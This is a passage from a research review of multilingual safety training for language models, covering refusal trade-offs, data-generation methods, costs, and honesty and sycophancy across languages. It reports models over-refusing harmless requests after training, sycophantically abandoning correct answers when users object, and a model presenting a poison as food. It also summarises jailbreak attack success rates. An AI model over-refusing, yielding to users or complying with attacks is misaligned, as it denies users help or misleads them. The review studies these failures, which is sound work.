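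Starting refusal rates explain part of the difference between the models. Apertus already refused many harmless requests, so training had unnecessary refusals to correct, while Olmo refused almost none outside English. But Llama-3.1-8B began nearly as low as Olmo and ended at an average of only 5.3%, so a pilot on one model is a poor guide to how the same data will affect another. Llama's rate still rose from zero to 14.8% in Irish and from 2.9% to 13.3% in Welsh.

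### What SFT and DPO each did

The table shows average over-refusal across all 60 languages at each stage of training, in percent.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |

SFT achieved most of the drop in attack success but made all three models refuse more harmless requests. DPO then reversed much of the increase in refusals while keeping attack success low, probably because of the pairs it used. After SFT, Apertus almost never complied with a harmful request, which left few unsafe answers to use as rejected examples. As a result, 53,184 of its 58,272 DPO pairs came from harmless requests, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal, so this stage mostly taught the model when not to refuse.

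The SFT data already contained many harmless requests, including short ones such as "Write..." or "Explain...". Neuwinger and colleagues added the short ones because short requests in their safety data were otherwise paired almost only with refusals, and a model could learn to treat short requests as suspect. Many of the extra refusals after SFT were partial, and most of the increase disappeared when another judge counted only full refusals. A hedged answer is a smaller loss than a refusal, but it is the kind of loss that Yoon and colleagues found in the milder collections.

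Training also reduced general ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4% and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. The researchers suspect that the quality of the ordinary instructions they mixed in caused the drop, so a better mixture might prevent some of it.

### Some "harmless" requests may not be harmless

The safety experts who checked the prompts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They thought some of the requests labeled harmless could be dangerous in some contexts. A sensible model might refuse some of these, so the ideal score on this test is above zero and the published rates probably overstate the problem.

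Disputed labels can't explain Olmo's increase, though, because the researchers used the same requests before and after training. The labels could still change how we interpret the increase. If a third of the "harmless" Swahili requests were dubious, then Olmo refused too few of the requests before training (0.3%) and too many after it (45.1%). The experts didn't check any Swahili prompts, so this interpretation is a guess.

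OR-Bench has a similar flaw. Neuwinger and colleagues used their judge to check it and found that around 20% of its supposedly harmless requests were harmful. Yoon and colleagues took two thirds of their requests from OR-Bench and its harder subset, and told their judge to prefer the fuller answer, so some of the Safety Cost they measured may be correct caution. Since every language had the same requests, this affects the size of the Safety Cost more than the gap between languages.

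The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested, even when the labels are right. Qwen3.5-27B, which gave almost no unsafe answers in any language, refused an average of 3.5% of the harmless twins made from blunt requests. It refused 17.0% of those made from jailbreak-style requests, and 31.1% of harmless requests inside a jailbreak's cover story. A developer should test over-refusal on the kinds of requests its users send.

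### How much safety data is too much?

In 2023, Deng and colleagues directly varied the share of safety data. They used ChatGPT to write 50 English examples, some pairing unsafe requests with refusals and others pairing ordinary requests with answers, and to translate them into nine languages. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the result. The table shows what happened as the share of unsafe requests grew.

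| Share of safety data (%) | Safe answers to harmful prompts (%) | Accuracy on ordinary tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7 | 46.7 |
| 30 | 63.5 | 41.4 |
| 70 | 82.2 | 40.8 |
| 100 | 90.7 | 35.3 |

The model became safer and less useful as the share of safety data rose. The accuracy figures average two multiple-choice tests, and nearly all of the clear decline came from one, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on that test fell from 40.0% to 23.3%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options, which suggests that the model was often refusing or failing to choose an option. The researchers thought their refusals were too curt and suggested training on fuller explanations of why a request is dangerous. The model is long out of date, and test accuracy is only an indirect measure of over-refusal.

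More recently, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary English instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. With randomly chosen safety examples, the attack success rate was 27.4% at 150 examples, 8.7% at 500 and 7.1% at 1,000. Refusals of the harmless XSTest requests rose noticeably with the number of safety examples. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples therefore lowered the attack success rate by only 1.6 points, while unwanted refusals increased.

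Fewer examples were enough when they were better chosen. When Pham and colleagues used only clear refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories of harm, 150 examples lowered the attack success rate to 20.4%. This is mildly encouraging for an equal split that leaves each language with fewer than 200 examples, though the experiment covered only English and one older model.

These results are another reason not to put most of the safety data in the worst-served language. Beyond some point, extra refusal examples there will do little for safety and will make the model less useful to that language's speakers. The mix of examples also matters. Apertus was trained on a large amount of safety data and still refused fewer harmless requests afterwards, probably because so many of its examples showed it answering them. The safety data for a language should therefore include answers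 to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as refusals.

### The worst-served language when both errors count

The next table shows, in percent, how training changed both error rates for some of the languages Neuwinger and colleagues tested. The last column applies two illustrative ceilings to the trained models, 5% for attack success and 15% for over-refusal.

| Model and language | Attack success | Over-refusal | Within both ceilings? |
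|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, English | 1.3 → 0.3 | 10.3 → 10.1 | Yes |
| Olmo, Amharic | 5.8 → 23.1 | 0.6 → 0.0 | No, too many unsafe answers |
| Olmo, Estonian | 16.4 → 2.0 | 0.4 → 43.6 | No, too many refusals |
| Olmo, Swahili | 20.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 45.1 | No, too many refusals |
| Apertus, Swahili | 13.9 → 1.4 | 7.1 → 10.5 | Yes |
| Apertus, Zulu | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 | No, too many unsafe answers |
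| Apertus, Yoruba | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 | No, too many refusals |

On attack success alone, Amharic is the worst-served language for the trained Olmo and Swahili is among the best. If the developer simply adds the two rates, Swahili becomes the worst, at 46.1, and Amharic's 23.1 is close to the average. (As noted earlier, Olmo's Amharic rate may rest on only a handful of answers.)

Adding the rates treats a point of over-refusal as equal to a point of attack success, which few developers would accept. A more general score is

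score_g = λ · A_g + O_g

where A_g is the attack success rate in language g, O_g is the over-refusal rate, and λ is how much a point of attack success counts relative to a point of over-refusal. Amharic becomes Olmo's worst language again once λ is slightly above 2. The choice of λ should reflect how often people send each kind of request as well as how much harm each error does. If harmless look-alikes are 20 times as common as harmful requests, an unsafe answer would have to be about 40 times as bad as an unwanted refusal to put Amharic last. That is easy to believe for help with a weapon and much less so for a tasteless joke.

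A two-sided ceiling avoids choosing one exchange rate for everything. The developer sets a limit for each error and requires every language to meet both:

A_g ≤ a and O_g ≤ o, for every language g

Measuring both unsafe answers and unwanted refusals also shows which training examples to add next. If a language has too many unsafe answers, the developer adds refusals in that language. If it has too many unwanted refusals, the developer adds harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, or removes some of the refusals. Olmo's next Swahili examples should be helpful answers, but a developer looking only at attack success would see nothing left to fix. If the model does badly on both measures in a language, it may not understand the language well enough for either kind of example to help much.

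Limits on over-refusal need to allow for sampling error. If a model refuses 20 of 200 harmless requests in a language, its measured over-refusal rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%. A developer who wants to be confident of staying under 15% should therefore aim for a measured rate of 10% or less. Fluent speakers should first check that the requests really are harmless, because if harmful ones are mislabelled, a strict limit would push the model to answer requests it should refuse.

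Refusal rates still don't show whether answers have become vaguer or less complete. A developer can isolate these effects better than outside researchers can by keeping a version of the model trained on the same ordinary instructions without the safety data. Fluent speakers can then compare the two versions' answers to harmless requests in each language, without needing a copy altered to stop refusing.

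## How can safety be taught in a language with little training data?

Existing text contains few safety examples in languages such as Swahili or Tibetan, so developers have to create them. They can do this cheaply with machine translation or automatically filled templates, or they can pay fluent speakers to write new examples, which is expensive. Several newer methods reuse a model's existing behavior in English, so they need few or no example answers in the new language.

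### Three ways to make examples

| Source of examples | Main cost | Typical scale | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Computing time, plus fluent speakers if anyone checks the result | Up to hundreds of thousands | Stilted wording, leftover English, foreign names and settings |
| Templates filled with local terms | Computing time for models that write and check | Up to millions | Repeated scenarios, doubtful labels, unnoticed grammar errors |
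| Native writing or correction | Wages and recruitment | Hundreds or thousands | Small numbers, gaps in coverage |

Machine translation is inexpensive, but its output often needs correction. When Hawkins and colleagues translated ordinary fine-tuning data into Hindi, a reviewer judged the first attempt poor because it kept so many English words. The researchers improved the results by telling the translation model to assume that the reader knew no English and to prefer everyday words to formal Sanskrit ones. This change took little effort, but someone who reads Hindi had to check the output before training began.

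Translation faults can be much worse in a language with less text. *TFD* (2025), a collection of Tibetan training data, includes translated safety prompts. Two Tibetan specialists and five trained annotators rated the output of two translation systems 0.85 and 1.90 out of 5 for cultural fit. Common problems included mechanical wording in sensitive passages and word-for-word translations with unnatural syntax.

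Native speakers can correct translations instead of writing everything themselves. For *IndoSafety* (2025), they corrected machine translations of 500 prompts into Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, as well as model-written versions in colloquial Indonesian. With the originals, that made 2,500 test prompts. But GPT-4o wrote the safe answers for the project's 2,014 training prompts.

Filtering out bad translations takes less work than correcting them. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) tests this approach in Hindi. The researchers combined the same 200,000 English examples with between 20,000 and 100,000 filtered Hindi ones, and also trained on Hindi alone. These tests can show how much filtered Hindi is enough and whether English helps, but not how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between the two languages,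 because each run used either all of the English examples or none.

### Templates multiply a small set of scenarios

Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages without hiring translators. Their process had five main steps:

1. A model replaces the dangerous words in an English prompt with labelled blanks, such as "illicit substance". A second model checks that the template still makes sense.
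2. The first model translates the text around the blanks. If the checker finds a fault, the model rewrites only the faulty phrases, up to three times.
3. The model paraphrases each translated template twice and fills all three versions in five ways, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts per original in each language.
4. It also fills the blanks with harmless terms. Only 52% of these prompts passed the check, and in a parallel run on the test prompts, most of the rejected ones were still dangerous.
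5. Where a local group, institution or event fits, the model writes another version around it. About 28% of templates accepted a local term.

Templates add much more variety in wording than in subject. Each English original produced about 17 prompts per language, all with the same scenario. Nearly all of the originals were jailbreaks, and erotic content was the largest category, at 22% of the final prompts. A developer worried about medical advice or scams would need to start from different originals, because adding blanks and paraphrases doesn't introduce new subjects.

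The automatic checks also made mistakes. In an early version, the checking model sometimes generated an explanation of why a prompt was harmful, followed by the opposite verdict. The researchers fixed this by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement and combining the answers in code. They also tried an automatic grammar check but dropped it after a German trial, in which most of the errors it flagged were not errors and some of its corrections introduced new ones. Such a check is unlikely to work in Amharic either.

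Another weakness is that safety experts endorsed only 65% of the harmless labels. This matters more for training than for testing, because the developer pairs the "harmless" prompts with helpful answers and may teach the model to answer some requests it should decline. If the checking budget is small, it would probably be best spent on having fluent speakers review the harmless prompts first.

A developer may need far fewer than 1.8 million prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a sample that works out to roughly 2,000 safety examples per language, including helpful answers to harmless requests. That was enough to cut attack success from 16% to 2%, as described earlier.

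### Making translated prompts look alike inside the model

If a model already refuses a request in English, a developer can try to make the same request in Bengali produce a similar internal state. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, do this by adding a loss to ordinary safety training in one language.

The developer feeds the model the same prompt in several languages and records its activations for each version. An extra loss falls as these activations point in more similar directions, while the ordinary loss teaches the model how to answer in English. Each update uses both losses, so the model learns to refuse in English while its representations of the prompt in different languages become more alike.

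The method requires translated prompts in the new language but no answers. Bu and colleagues report that it improves safety across several kinds of model and training method, with limited effect on general usefulness. This fits the evidence that models use much of the same mechanism to refuse requests in different languages. But a bad translation could do harm, because the loss would train the model to treat two different requests as the same.

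### Copying the English preference for safe answers

MPO, which earlier sections mentioned briefly, uses a small number of translated answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start by measuring how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in each language. They call this the reward gap:

gap = (1/|y_s|) log π(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) log π(y_u | x)

Here x is the prompt, y_s and y_u are the safe and unsafe answers, |y| is an answer's length in tokens, and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Dividing by length stops longer answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

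For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. A gap of 1.58 means that a typical token in the safe answer is almost five times as probable as one in the unsafe answer. In Bengali, it is only 4% more probable.

Training then minimises

loss = (β · gap in the new language − gap in English)² + change in the English representation

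The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. The second term penalises changes in how the model represents English prompts. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even when the translations are garbled, whereas MPO's loss pushes the gap back down if it overshoots the target.

Zhao and colleagues used only 100 preference pairs per language, translated with Google Translate. The next table compares MPO with DPO, both trained on these pairs and tested on MultiJail. The figures are failure rates, meaning the percentage of answers that were unsafe or irrelevant, so they aren't the same as the attack success rates used elsewhere. The average covers English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

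| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

DPO halved the average rate but barely changed the rate in Swahili, while MPO lowered it in every language. The gains were smaller for Gemma-2-9B. Its average rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%, and its rate in Bengali, the highest of any language, fell only from 20.3% to 16.5%.

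More data didn't help much. As the researchers raised the number of pairs per language from 100 to 400, every method had diminishing returns, and some of the methods they compared with MPO got worse. The choice of reference language mattered more, because MPO can only spread a preference that the model already has in some language. Using the Swahili gap as the target instead of the English one raised the average failure rate to 44.5%, well above the rate before training.

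### Why a retest found no gain

In the retest by Neuwinger and colleagues described earlier, the public MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 3.9% on MultiJail, compared with 3.3% for the original. The average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 5.1% with MPO and 4.3% without. The overall difference is about 17 answers out of 2,835, which is weak evidence that MPO made the model worse. The retest provides better evidence that the large published gain doesn't show up under a different test.

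Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless the model gave a meaningful refusal, while Neuwinger and colleagues counted it as successful only if the answer was unsafe. If a model answered a Korean question about bombs with a confused paragraph about cooking, the attack would be successful only under the first rule.

The different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between the starting rates. Llama failed on 52.4% of Korean prompts under the first rule, while its average attack success rate across Korean, Arabic and Thai was 4.1% under the second. MPO may have mostly turned confused or evasive answers into clear refusals. If so, it would help users but wouldn't stop many dangerous answers. The teams also used different judges, and the public model may differ from the one in the published experiments.

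A low starting rate leaves less room for improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Neuwinger and colleagues cut the same average to 0.9% by training in 44 languages. A retest on their harder HarmBench prompts would be more informative, since Llama starts at 16% there.

Miao and colleagues also report a large gain from MPO, but this doesn't appear to confirm the result independently. In the languages both papers cover, their MPO figures match those of Zhao and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Miao and colleagues probably copied them.

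*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* provides a more useful comparison because it reports MPO results for models that Zhao and colleagues didn't test. On Llama-3-8B, MPO cut the average MultiJail failure rate from 21.2% to 11.8%, again counting invalid answers as failures. The rate for Swahili fell from 69.5% to 14.9%, but the rate for Bengali rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. So MPO's gains partly carry over to another model under the original kind of scoring, but a developer can't assume that every language will benefit.

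### Learning from the model's own English reasoning

Self-distillation trains a model on its own behaviour and needs no example answers in any language. The researchers start with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both English and Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The student gets only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's predictions for each token towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays frozen.

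In one version the student writes the practice answers, and in the other the teacher writes them. Both versions give some tokens more weight than others:

weight = (1 − teacher's uncertainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

For example, if the teacher predicts "cannot" as the next word with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For a filler word with an uncertainty of 0.6 and a student probability of 0.7, the weight is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Most of the training therefore goes to the words that determine whether the model refuses.

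The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested in ten languages. The training data included no Swahili or Javanese. The table gives MultiJail failure rates for the version in which the teacher writes the answers.

| Model | Average | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 21.2 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 2.9 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
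| Qwen3-8B, before | 21.7 | 22.2 | 94.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 9.9 | 4.8 | 63.8 | 17.5 |

The method worked very well for Llama in languages it hadn't trained on. When the student wrote the answers instead, Javanese was still the worst language, but its rate fell to 5.1%.

Qwen's poor Swahili result is mostly a failure of language. Of the 63.8%, 57.1 points were invalid answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. Qwen wrote safe reasoning in English but then couldn't produce a usable answer in Swahili, and more safety training is unlikely to fix that.

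The researchers tested general ability with exam questions and school mathematics, which would reveal little about over-refusal. Another weakness is that they trained only on requests from a safety dataset. Some of the comparison models also seem to have been badly trained. After SFT, Llama-3-8B scored 17.7% on a four-option exam, below the 25% expected from guessing, so beating it on general ability means little.

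### Does the reasoning need translating too?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a training example has 600 words of reasoning and a 100-word answer, there is seven times as much text to translate as there would be with the answer alone.

The self-distillation results suggest that developers can often leave the reasoning in English. Telling the teacher to reason in English, as well as showing it the English request, cut the average failure rate from 7.0% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 10.0% for Qwen3-8B. Chinese reasoning with a Chinese version of the request worked nearly as well for Qwen, at 11.8%. The experiments didn't test reasoning in a low-resource language, which might do better or worse.

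Developers still need to check a model's answers when it reasons in English. Qwen's safe reasoning didn't help a Swahili speaker who got an unreadable reply. If a developer shows the reasoning to users, those who can't read English also can't see why the model refused.

### Training only the shared pathways

Miao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train only the pathways that carry refusals. The training data paired harmful English requests with safe answers and included translations of both.

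On Llama-3.1-8B, the MultiJail rate in Korean, the worst language before training, fell from 52.4% to 2.0%. The rate in Bengali, the worst language afterwards, fell from 49.5% to 10.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, the Bengali rate fell from 20.3% to 4.1%. To see how much the choice of pathways mattered, the researchers also tried training an equally large random part of the model, the whole model, or a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead. The table gives average MultiJail rates in percent.

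| Model | Before | Random part | Whole model | LoRA | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 8.3 |

For Llama, most of the improvement came from the translated data, since training a random part of the model worked almost as well as training the chosen pathways. For Gemma, LoRA matched the pathway method. Only Qwen benefited greatly from training the right pathways, though its starting rate is uncertain, as discussed earlier.

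The method's clearer advantage is that it does little damage to other skills. Llama's score on multilingual school mathematics went from 40.7% to 40.9%, while training the whole model caused the largest changes in ability. Limiting this damage could make it easier to add languages later. The developer still has to translate both requests and answers, however, so the examples are no cheaper to produce.

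### Ordinary data can undo the training

Developers often train a model on ordinary instructions in a new language to make it more useful in that language, but some of these instructions can weaken its refusals. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for removing the riskiest ones.

The researchers first slightly strengthened and weakened each layer of a model and measured how the number of safe answers changed, using an average of 2,000 requests per language in 18 languages. One layer mattered across many languages, while others mattered mainly in a few, such as Japanese and Korean. The researchers then compared the activations for each candidate example with those for known safe and unsafe answers, and kept the 20% of examples that looked safest.

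Across four models, fine-tuning on the filtered data led to about 61% fewer harmful answers than fine-tuning on randomly chosen data. A simpler filter that used a single layer led to about 55% fewer, so most of the benefit doesn't require finding special layers for each language.

This filtering can protect a language without any new safety examples in it, but it discards 80% of the data. A developer with 500,000 Spanish instructions can discard that much and still have 100,000 left. A developer with 3,000 Yoruba instructions would have only 600, and would probably do better to remove just the few riskiest examples and have a fluent speaker review the borderline ones.

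### The price of one more language

The methods differ mainly in how much text someone has to write or check in the new language. Suppose, with invented prices, that it costs 1 cent to produce a text by machine, 50 cents to check it, and $3 to have a native speaker write it. The table also includes a $204 test for each language, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts that a machine translates and a fluent speaker checks.

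| Method | Training texts in the new language | Training data | Languages covered by $20,000, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native writing | 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers | $6,000 | 3 |
| Checked translation, including pathway training | 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers | $1,020 | 16 |
| Consistency loss or self-distillation | 1,000 checked prompts | $510 | 28 |
| MPO | 100 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, all checked | $153 | 56 |
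| Templates | 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers, with 200 texts checked | $120 | 61 |

These prices are for data only, and the methods may not protect equally well. For the two cheapest methods, testing a model in a language costs more than training it in that language. A developer who skips the test could cover more languages, but wouldn't know in which of them the training had worked.

Training methods that need no example answers save less money than their developers suggest. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* estimates the cost of answers at zero for its own method, $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference methods such as DPO, at GPT-4o's prices. These figures exclude translating the requests, which came from a dataset professionals had already proofread. Even $1,200 is small compared with the wages of fluent speakers in several languages. The bigger advantage is that the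 model isn't trained to imitate badly translated answers.

All the training methods depend on the model understanding the language. MPO, self-distillation, the consistency loss and pathway training depend on it most, because they are meant to connect a new language to behaviour the model already has. Native examples and templates can teach a few new words and phrases, but a few thousand safety examples are a poor substitute for pretraining text. When most answers are unreadable, as with Qwen in Swahili, the developer should first spend the money on ordinary text in that language.

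### Filtering requests in English instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter the requests it receives. The system translates each request into English, and a separate classifier blocks the dangerous ones. The system can check the model's answers in the same way. This can work even if the main model handles the language poorly, as long as the translator handles it well.

The filter costs money on every request, while training data is a one-time cost. If translating and checking a request costs a twentieth of a cent, the $1,020 for checked translations in the table would pay for about two million requests. A language with 1,000 requests a day would take more than five years to reach that number, and one with a million a day would take about two days. On cost alone, the filter makes most sense for languages with few users.

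Machine translation also tends to be worst in languages with little training data. If a translator misses a slang word for a drug, a dangerous request would look harmless in translation. Deng and colleagues reported agreement between GPT-4 and human labellers, which shows that a model can judge translated text fairly well. But both were judging translations, so that check couldn't reveal a danger lost in translation.

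The filter also doesn't protect a model that people download and run without it. For a hosted model, the filter could cover the smallest languages while the developer builds up training data, as long as fluent speakers first test the translator on dangerous requests.

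## Do honesty and harmlessness need the same split as refusal?

Honesty and harmlessness probably don't need the same split as refusal. Nearly all the evidence on transfer so far concerns refusal, which transfers unusually easily between languages because one response fits many requests. A model that has learned to decline requests for help with bombs, poisons and burglary can give much the same answer in any language it understands.

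Honesty training is harder to share across languages than refusal training because the right answer depends on what the model knows in each language. Suppose a training example asks when a treaty was signed, and the preferred answer confidently gives the year. If the model knows the year when asked in English but not in Hausa, training on a Hausa translation may teach it to sound sure about things it doesn't know. A developer can translate refusal examples, but has to find out what the model knows in a language before writing honesty examples in it.

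Harmlessness is somewhere in between. A joke about someone's stammer is hurtful almost anywhere, but a proverb or a nickname for an ethnic group may be inflammatory in one region and mean nothing to people outside it.

### Ignorance is not dishonesty

Most multilingual tests record only accuracy, so they don't measure whether a model is honest about what it doesn't know. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two models each get 50 of 100 Hausa questions right. The first answers the remaining 50 wrongly, while the second gives 10 wrong answers and says "I don't know" to 40. The second model is much more honest, but both have the same accuracy.

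*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) is one such test and covers six African languages. Professional translators translated about 800 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions about health, law and other subjects. The models tested are now old, but few other studies cover truthfulness in these languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English | Average of six African languages | Weakest language |
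|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.5 | 69.3 | Amharic, 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 58.1 | Yoruba, 51.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 57.7 | Yoruba, 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 32.3 | Northern Sotho, 29.0 |

Poor understanding of the language may not explain the whole gap in truthfulness. GPT-4o answered 92.7% of school science questions correctly in Zulu, close to its 94.9% in English, yet its truthfulness score was 61.5% in Zulu and 80.4% in English. But the science questions were easy, and many of the misconceptions in the truthfulness test were American or European, so the model may have lacked the knowledge it needed in Zulu.

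A model's factual errors can be dangerous even when the user's request is harmless. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked the model in Hausa about the health benefits of *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison. The model described the first as moringa leaves and the second as a locust, and presented both as good to eat. In a survey of 61 people, 98% recognised the products as toxic.

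Inuwa-Dutse argues that the model gave these answers because it puts fluent Hausa ahead of safety. A simpler explanation that fits the transcripts is that the model hadn't learned the words and guessed. The questions were also worded as if the products were healthy, and a few chosen transcripts can't show how often this happens. But GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave unsafe answers in the 60-language test described earlier, which included Hausa. More refusal training probably wouldn't help here, because a question about a poison seems harmless to a model that mistakes the poison for a vegetable.

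### Confidence and invented facts

Two smaller sets of results suggest that invented facts are more common in languages with less text. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) ran automatic detectors on answers in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. For the smallest of five models, up to 60% of answers contained at least one invention, with the highest rate in Icelandic. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers were free of inventions in English, compared with 24% in low-resource languages. A training method that links languages raised the figure for one model to 54% in Tamil and 46% in Malay, without needing task examples in each language. Transfer between languages may therefore reduce some of the problem.

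Developers can separately measure how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between the two is called calibration error. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports higher calibration error in low-resource languages in all four of its sets of results (36.6 points against 17.4 in the widest case).

Ordinary fine-tuning can worsen a model's calibration in languages it doesn't include. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on general instructions in high-resource languages, then gave them the same exam in 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was absent from the training data, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

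They also tested label smoothing, a remedy that adds little computation. It trains the model to give each answer token a probability of about 90%, rather than the 100% that ordinary SFT aims for, and to spread the rest over all the other tokens. The table gives the calibration error over the whole exam, in percentage points, for one of the training sets.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT with smoothing |
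|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Smoothing improved calibration across languages without any examples in low-resource languages, and it changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in these runs. This is the clearest sign that part of honesty can transfer between languages. However, Huang and colleagues measured the probabilities the models gave to exam options, and a well-calibrated model may still never write "I'm not sure".

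The wording of an answer is what matters to most users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest rate among the languages tested. Mandarin has plenty of text, so a developer can't assume that only low-resource languages need attention.

Models also seem to represent internally whether a question has a false premise, but often fail to use that information when they answer. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to spot false-premise questions, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" At the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer. But the model itself handled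 only 31% of false-premise questions correctly in English, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao.

Telling the model that the premise might be false raised these figures to 42%, 12% and 2%. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B did better even without the hint, at 59% in English, 33% in Khmer and 31% in Lao. The improvement from the hint resembles the earlier finding that models often detect a harmful request without refusing it. But the hint helped the smaller model little in Khmer and Lao, probably because the model lacked the language skills or the facts to answer well.

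### Agreeing with a user's mistakes

A model that can answer a question correctly may still change its answer when a user objects, a failure known as sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages. They wrote two fixed replies to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing, and recorded which had the higher probability per token under the model. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of prompts where the agreeing reply was more probable. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from ordinary instruction data.

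| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that models collude with users more in these languages. The results could also mean that the models didn't understand the replies. A model that understood neither reply would choose each about half the time, and most of the high rates are close to 50%. The gap was also about the same for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, as guessing would produce. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, as in the high-resource one. It did far worse in Khmer and Lao, so whatever helped it in Indian languages didn't extend to those two.

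Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated not knowing an answer from giving in to an objection. They asked three models 100 questions from each of two tests in six languages, then objected to the answers in four ways, such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?" They counted how often each model changed an answer that was initially correct.

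The results don't track how much text each language has. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English, its strongest language, and only 10% in Japanese, its weakest. GPT-5.4 mini gave in about 21% of the time on average, with little difference between languages. Prompts that made the models reason step by step worked better than instructions not to give in. But all six languages have plenty of text, so the study can't show what happens in Hausa or Khmer.

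A model that corrects the user may still do so too gently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The prompts contained a false statement and asked for study resources or academic papers about it. The models pushed back in 65% of their answers. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the answers that pushed back did so only indirectly, for example by saying they wanted to correct "one small thing".

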